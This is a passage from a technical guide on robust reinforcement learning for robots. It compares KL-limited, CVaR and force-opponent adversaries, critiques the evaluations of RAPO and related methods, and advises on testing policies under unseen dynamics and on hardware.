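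A force budget is also harder to interpret than a KL budget, which converts directly into a confidence level. Pinto and colleagues describe training against a stronger opponent as training the policy on a lower percentile of its returns, but no formula converts newtons into that percentile. Too much force also makes learning unstable, and a strong enough opponent can prevent the robot from ever succeeding.

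Later work found more problems with RARL. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that RARL can fail to converge even for linear systems with quadratic costs, and that it has no explicit way to avoid catastrophic events. The paper is part of a growing body of work that has replaced RARL by trying to make adversarial training more stable. KL-limited weights avoid one source of instability because they don't require training an opponent, but the weights can still oscillate.

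*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) makes the broader criticism that RARL and its relatives assume a set of disturbances tuned so that preparing for the worst of them gives the best policy in use. Its method, FARR, aims for good performance in the real environment even when the adversary could select unrealistically hard variations. With a KL adversary, the prior is a simpler safeguard against unrealistic models. An engineer can keep a doubtful model in the ensemble with a prior weight of 1%, and at κ = 0.1 the adversary can raise that weight to no more than about 8%.

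A force opponent is preferable when the danger is physical disturbance, such as people bumping into the robot, or contact forces that no version of the simulator models accurately.

### Matching the adversary to the doubt

The easiest way to decide is to train with domain randomization and compare the policy's returns across the models. KL-limited weights are a good choice if the returns differ a lot and every model is credible. If the differences come from one or two models that look wrong, it is better to repair or remove those models first, and CVaR limits the damage from any faulty ones that remain.

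If the policy does much worse in a few runs on the real system than under any model in the ensemble, no reweighting of the models will help. The engineer then needs new models or an adversary that can change the dynamics themselves.

The methods can also be combined. For example, a force opponent could act inside each simulator while KL-limited weights determine how much each simulator counts. That would cover both pushes and an unknown mass, but it would bring back the difficulty of training an opponent.

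| Adversary | What it may change | What it cannot reach | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (domain randomization) | Nothing | Any weights other than the prior | None |
| KL-limited weights | One set of weights over the ensemble | Dynamics outside the ensemble | Scoring K models, then a bisection |
| CVaR (EPOpt) | The same weights, each capped at 1/α times the prior | Dynamics outside the sampled range, or weights above the cap | Simulating episodes that it then discards, 90% of them at α = 0.1 |
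| Worst model at each step (REAL) | Which model generates each transition | Next states that no model predicts | Training a second policy |
| KL ball around the next state (DR-SAC) | The probabilities of generated next states | Next states that the learned model never generates | Up to 2.6 times SAC's training time |
| Wasserstein set (DR-PETS) | Each network's predictions, by a small amount | Errors too large for the linear approximation | Sensitivities for every network and candidate plan |
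| Force opponent (RARL) | Forces on chosen parts of the body | Errors that those forces can't imitate | Training a second policy on its own runs |

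## Testing the policy under dynamics it was not trained on

All of these adversaries leave some dynamics out, so a policy can look robust throughout training and still fail on the real system. An engineer should therefore test it on dynamics that training did not include, starting with quick parameter sweeps in simulation and finishing on hardware. Kim and Sreenath ran some of these simulation tests for RAPO, on four walking and running robots and a quadrotor.

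### Fixing the ranges before training

Before training starts, the engineer should write down the range of every physical parameter in the ensemble and set aside the models for the final test. Every algorithm in the comparison should train on the same ranges, because a policy trained on light robots has an unfair advantage when tested on them.

Kim and Sreenath call parameter values between 0.8 and 1.2 times nominal *in-distribution*, meaning inside the training range, and values beyond that *out-of-distribution*. They gave every algorithm the same number of rollouts and the same network size, but they don't state the range of the simulators in RAPO's ensemble or the range from which the domain randomization and EPOpt baselines drew their models.

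RAPO may have trained on a wider range than 0.8 to 1.2. On Walker2d, it did better at 0.5 times the nominal inertia than at 0.6, which the paper attributes to reweighting towards difficult models. But if the ensemble stopped at 0.8, the adversary could at most put more weight on 0.8, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0.5. So either the explanation is wrong, and the dip at 0.6 may be chance variation between seeds, or RAPO trained on some of the dynamics that count as out-of-distribution in the test. If it did and the baselines didn't, part of its advantage comes from the wider range.

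With 16 models, RAPO also takes at least 17 simulator steps for each one that PPO takes, so it uses more computation for the same number of rollouts. Running domain randomization for 17 times as many steps would show whether it catches up with RAPO. The paper doesn't give the training ranges or the values of κ and ε, which an independent group would need to repeat the experiment.

### Changing one parameter at a time

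The simplest test changes one parameter and leaves the others at their nominal values. Kim and Sreenath did this for mass, inertia, friction and motor torque on Walker2d and the other three robots, testing 11 values of each parameter from 0.5 to 1.5. They trained each algorithm with five seeds and plotted the mean return with a 95% confidence interval. They give no numbers for these sweeps, so readers can use the curves to rank the algorithms more reliably than to estimate the gaps between them.

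Inside the training range, RAPO's returns stayed close to plain PPO's, so its robustness sacrificed little performance there. Outside it, Kim and Sreenath report that RAPO beat domain randomization and domain randomization beat plain PPO on all four robots. The gaps were smallest on the four-legged Ant. On HalfCheetah, PPO's returns fell sharply outside the training range, and domain randomization only delayed the fall. On Hopper, the robot most sensitive to changed dynamics, PPO and RARL both lost return quickly, while EPOpt was stable but overcautious.

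RAPO occasionally beat PPO even at the nominal values, where an adversary should be a handicap. Kim and Sreenath think the exponential weighting makes training updates less noisy. If so, steadier training may also explain some of RAPO's advantage at other values. Comparing the variance of the updates with and without the adversary would help separate this effect from robustness to changed dynamics.

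The friction sweep tests less than it appears to, because three of the six out-of-distribution values, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, are no harder than the nominal one. On every robot, returns were flat for friction at or above the nominal value, since the frictional force on a foot that already grips without slipping doesn't change on a rougher floor. An engineer who gets a flat curve can check for this by replaying the same actions in the nominal and altered simulators and comparing the states. If the states match, the flat curve isn't evidence of robustness.

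### What each part of RAPO contributes

Kim and Sreenath also trained reduced versions of RAPO and repeated the sweeps on all four robots.

| Version | Returns in the sweeps |
|---|---|
| Full RAPO | Highest or tied in the training range, and the most stable outside it |
| Model weights fixed at the prior | Close to full RAPO near the nominal values, but lower at both extremes |
| No AdvNet | Less robust, with wider confidence intervals and occasional dips |
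| Neither reweighting nor AdvNet | The steepest drop outside the training range |

Comparisons among the four versions are better evidence for reweighting than comparisons with other algorithms, because the four versions share the same prior over dynamics and the same training settings. The version with fixed weights also covered the same range of dynamics as the ensemble.

It is harder to tell whether RAPO needs both adversaries. The full version has two KL budgets, and removing one adversary leaves only one, so the reduced version trains against less distortion in total. Since both adversaries reweight the same simulators, adjusting the model weights alone with a larger κ might work as well as using both. Kim and Sreenath conclude that the two adversaries complement each other, but they would need this comparison to rule out the larger total budget as the explanation.

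The main text and the appendix also describe the version without AdvNet differently. In the main text, a numerical search finds the tilt that meets the transition budget ε, so there is still a transition adversary. In the appendix, the search sets the model weights instead, and there is no transition adversary. Comparing the full method with the main-text version would measure the benefit of predicting the tilt with a neural network, while comparing it with the appendix version would measure the benefit of having a transition adversary at all. The second comparison is more important for anyone deciding whether to implement one.

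Heatmaps of estimated value agree with the sweeps. The estimates rose across the whole range from 0.5 to 1.5 during training with reweighting, but stayed low outside the training range without it. These estimates come from RAPO's own critic, so they are not independent evidence.

### Changing several parameters at once

Four parameters with 11 values each give 14,641 combinations, and single-parameter sweeps cover only 41 of them. Some of the remaining combinations are harder than any single change. Increasing only the mass to 1.5 times nominal makes the ratio of weight to motor torque 1.5 times nominal. Increasing the mass to 1.2 times nominal and reducing the torque to 0.8 times nominal gives the same ratio, although both values are inside the training range. With 1.5 times the mass and half the torque, the ratio is three times nominal.

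Varying mass and inertia separately can also produce unrealistic robots. If a robot is heavier because its parts are denser, its inertia rises in the same proportion, so a realistic test should change both together.

A practical joint test starts with the corners, where every parameter is at one end of its range. Four parameters have 16 corners, so testing the corners of both the training range and the wider range takes 32 settings. Random combinations can then sample the interior. As with drawing an ensemble, 59 independent draws have a 95% chance of landing at least once in any particular region that makes up 5% of the volume.

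In Kim and Sreenath's test, a quadrotor has to move a load hanging from a flexible cable along a looping path. In the training range, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. For the out-of-distribution test, they used a 0.5 kg load and a 1 m cable, and at the same time doubled the range of the random forces and torques.

This is a severe change. The quadrotor itself weighs 0.28 kg, so with the test load it needs 47% more thrust to hover than with the heaviest load in the training range. A simple pendulum 1 m long swings back and forth in 2.0 seconds and one 0.5 m long in 1.4 seconds, so corrections timed for the shorter cable come too early.

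The errors in the table are root-mean-square distances between the load and its intended path, averaged over successful episodes. The last column roughly adjusts for crashes by counting each one as an error of 100 cm.

| Algorithm | Error in training range (cm) | Out-of-distribution error (cm) | Crashes | Out-of-distribution error with crashes counted (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% | 50.9 |
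| PPO with domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% | 24.8 |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% | 27.7 |
| RARL | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% | 36.4 |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% | 9.4 |

RAPO's error rose by 24% outside the training range, while PPO's more than doubled. The protection again made RAPO only slightly less accurate than PPO inside the range.

Leaving out the crashed episodes probably understates RAPO's lead, because the episodes a baseline survived were likely the easier ones. It also changes the order of the baselines: EPOpt has the lowest error among them on successful episodes, but domain randomization has a lower error than EPOpt when crashes are included. Counting each crashed episode as a 100 cm error is a judgement, chosen because Kim and Sreenath treat a position error above 1 m as a crash, along with ground contact or a tilt of more than 60 degrees. A higher figure might be appropriate if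 the load is fragile.

Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are 2.4 and 3.2 crashes. The smallest number of episodes that gives a whole number of crashes for every reported percentage is 100. That would fit 20 episodes for each of five seeds, but Kim and Sreenath don't describe the test that way.

If RAPO had no crashes in 20 independent episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With no crashes in 100 episodes, the limit would be 3%. Suppose that domain randomization had three crashes in 20 episodes. If it and RAPO were equally likely to crash, all three crashes would still fall on domain randomization about 12% of the time, so the difference could be luck. The difference from plain PPO is much clearer, since all eight crashes would fall on PPO only 0.2% of the time if it and RAPO were equally likely to crash.

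Kim and Sreenath average the tracking errors over ten trials and mention 95% confidence intervals but don't report them. Their only out-of-distribution setting combines a heavier load, a longer cable and stronger disturbances, so the test can't show which of these changes made the baselines crash or how much larger a shift RAPO could handle. Testing loads from 0.25 to 0.5 kg in small steps, at several cable lengths, would show where each policy starts to fail.

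### Measuring the change in nats

A sweep measures changes to the dynamics in physical units, while the adversary's budget is in nats. If the base models are known and the test dynamics are a mixture of them, one can calculate the KL divergence of the test weights from the prior and check whether it is within the budget. Liu and Xu ran an experiment where this is possible.

Their problem has 16 actions and lasts three steps. One state is a dead end that pays nothing, and another pays 1 on each later step. The action sets a number p, which in one of their settings ranges from 0 to 0.6. At the first step, the three base models work as follows:

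| Base model | With probability p | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dead end | Intermediate state |
| 2 | Paying state | Intermediate state |
| 3 | Paying state | Dead end |

The intermediate states give a reward of p on the second and third steps. A large p is therefore a risky choice that increases the return under models 2 and 3 but reduces it under model 1.

The nominal weights on the three models are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. Liu and Xu changed the first-step weights to q, 1 − q and 0, and tested policies for values of q between 0 and 1. Their transition probabilities give a policy that always picks p = 0.6 an expected return of 1.77 at q = 0 and 0.57 at q = 1. Picking p = 0.3 on the first step instead gives 1.59 and 0.99. This more cautious first step has the higher expected return once q exceeds about 0.29.

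Liu and Xu averaged over 100 episodes in each test environment and repeated the experiment ten times. The results have the shape this calculation predicts.

However, the KL limit can't explain the robust policies' advantage at large q, because model 1 has no nominal weight. Under models 2 and 3, a larger p is always better, so with the exact nominal weights the robust policy would match the non-robust one. Any advantage for the KL version must come from errors in the estimated weights or from the approximate search for the tilt. If the estimate gives model 1 a weight of just 0.7%, an adversary with a KL limit of 5 nats can put all its weight on model 1.

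A second experiment, with nominal first-step weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, is a fairer test because it gives model 1 some prior weight. Liu and Xu report that their algorithm learned robust policies in most cases, and that all the robust policies did better than the non-robust ones under large changes. But they don't describe any budgets smaller than the 5 and 10 nats of the main experiment, and moving all the weight onto model 1 takes only 2.3 nats.

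A smaller budget would test the theory more directly. Moving the first-step weights from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 requires a KL budget of 0.57 nats. Training with that budget and testing at every q would show whether the policy's return stays above its robust value up to q = 0.5, and how quickly the protection fades beyond that.

### Adding effects that the ensemble lacks

The ensemble could have included changes such as a heavier load or a weaker motor. The real system will also differ in ways that none of the simulators represents, so the test should include some of those differences.

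*Delay* is one of the easiest changes to add. The test program stores each action in a queue and applies it a few steps later. At 50 control steps per second, a three-step delay lasts 60 milliseconds, during which a falling 1 m pole with its weight at the top leans about 21% further. No combination of mass, friction and torque reproduces the effect of a delay, because the motion depends on an old action instead of the current one.

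*Contact* is harder to change realistically, since physics engines simplify it in different ways. A tester can make the ground softer or run the policy in a different engine. Kim and Sreenath used the Brax engine for Walker2d and MuJoCo for the quadrotor. Running the Walker2d policies in MuJoCo would show whether they depend on how Brax calculates footfalls.

*Wear* changes the dynamics during a run. For example, motor torque could fall steadily from 100% to 70% of nominal as the motors heat up. An episode-level mixture can include strong motors and weak motors, but not motors that weaken during a run.

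The tests should strengthen each effect until the policy fails. A result such as "falls in 10% of runs at a delay of 80 milliseconds" is more useful than a pass at 20 milliseconds, because the engineer can compare it with the hardware's delay. Kim and Sreenath's quadrotor simulator already includes motor lag, sensor noise and propeller downwash. These make the simulation more realistic, but they aren't new to a policy that trained with them.

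Researchers who design their own tests can also unintentionally choose changes that suit their method. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers often design robust policies for one type of uncertainty and evaluate them in one-off environments. RAPO's tests fit this description. Their open-source benchmark, by contrast, has more than sixty tasks in control and robotics, safe reinforcement learning and multi-agent problems. It can disrupt the states and rewards that an agent observes, the agent's actions, and the environment itself. Gu and colleagues found significant deficiencies in both the standard and the robust algorithms they tested on it.

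Disruptions to the environment are the most relevant for a policy trained on reweighted dynamics. Disrupted actions are closely related, because a robot that commands one torque and gets another ends up in an unexpected next state, just as it would with different motors. Disrupted observations are different, because the robot moves exactly as the simulator predicts but the policy receives the wrong state. Kim and Sreenath make the same distinction about the sensor noise in their quadrotor test. An adversary that only changes the dynamics gives no direct protection against bad sensors, so separate scores for each kind of disruption are more informative than one average over all of them.

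### Searching for the worst case

Grids and random draws can miss a small region in which the policy fails. One can search for such regions, for example by testing 100 random combinations of parameters and then trying small changes around the ten worst. The search should stay within limits set before training. Otherwise it will find cases that no policy could handle, such as a robot with almost no motor torque.

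The lowest score from a search is usually too low. Suppose that 100 models all have the same true return and that each estimate has a standard error of 9 points. The lowest estimate will then be about 23 points too low on average. Running fresh episodes at the worst setting and discarding the old ones removes this bias.

Each policy also needs its own search for worst-case dynamics. The worst dynamics for PPO may be easy for RAPO, so testing both on PPO's worst case would make RAPO look better than it is. Abdulsamad and colleagues' test on the spring system had this weakness. A fair comparison requires finding a worst case for each policy, running every policy on all of these cases, and comparing each policy's lowest return.

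Adding the worst case found by a search to the training ensemble is often a good idea. The final test then needs a new search, because the policy has been trained on the result of the old one.

### Testing on hardware and reporting the results

Kim and Sreenath ran all their tests in simulation, so it is unknown whether RAPO's advantage carries over to a real robot, where the policy would also face errors that nobody thought to simulate.

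The first runs should be on a tether or over a soft surface, with the robot close to its nominal condition. Added weights and different floors can come later. The engineer should record every state and action, then start each simulator from each recorded state and apply the same action. If the real next states regularly fall outside the spread of the simulators' predictions, the ensemble doesn't fully cover the real dynamics, even if the robot hasn't fallen.

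Low failure rates take many runs to establish. After n runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Demonstrating a rate below 1% takes 299 runs in a row without a failure, which is easy in simulation but slow on hardware. Repeated runs on one robot also measure the policy's failure rate on that robot only. If its mass happens to suit the policy, 299 successful runs are little evidence that the policy will work on a heavier robot.

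The results should begin with the return under nominal dynamics, so that readers can see how much robust training reduced it. They should report the worst tail separately, for example as the average return over the worst tenth of the test models. They should also give failures as counts such as "0 of 20", because "0%" alone hides the uncertainty that comes from a small number of trials.

For KL-limited weights, the engineer can also summarize the whole range by calculating the policy's robust value at several KL budgets. The calculation uses the policy's measured return under each test model and the same bisection as in training. Plotting these values for several policies shows which is best at each budget.

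Results should also cover several training seeds and list the return for each. With five seeds, a 95% confidence interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean, or about 0.06 in normalised return at RAPO's typical standard deviation across seeds. Running thousands of test episodes can't narrow this interval much, because most of the variation is between training runs.

Five seeds can also miss an occasional bad run. If one training run in five produces a policy that falls over, there is a 33% chance that none of the five seeds will produce one. The engineer will install a single policy on the robot, so that policy needs to go through the full set of tests, even if the policies from the other seeds did well on average.
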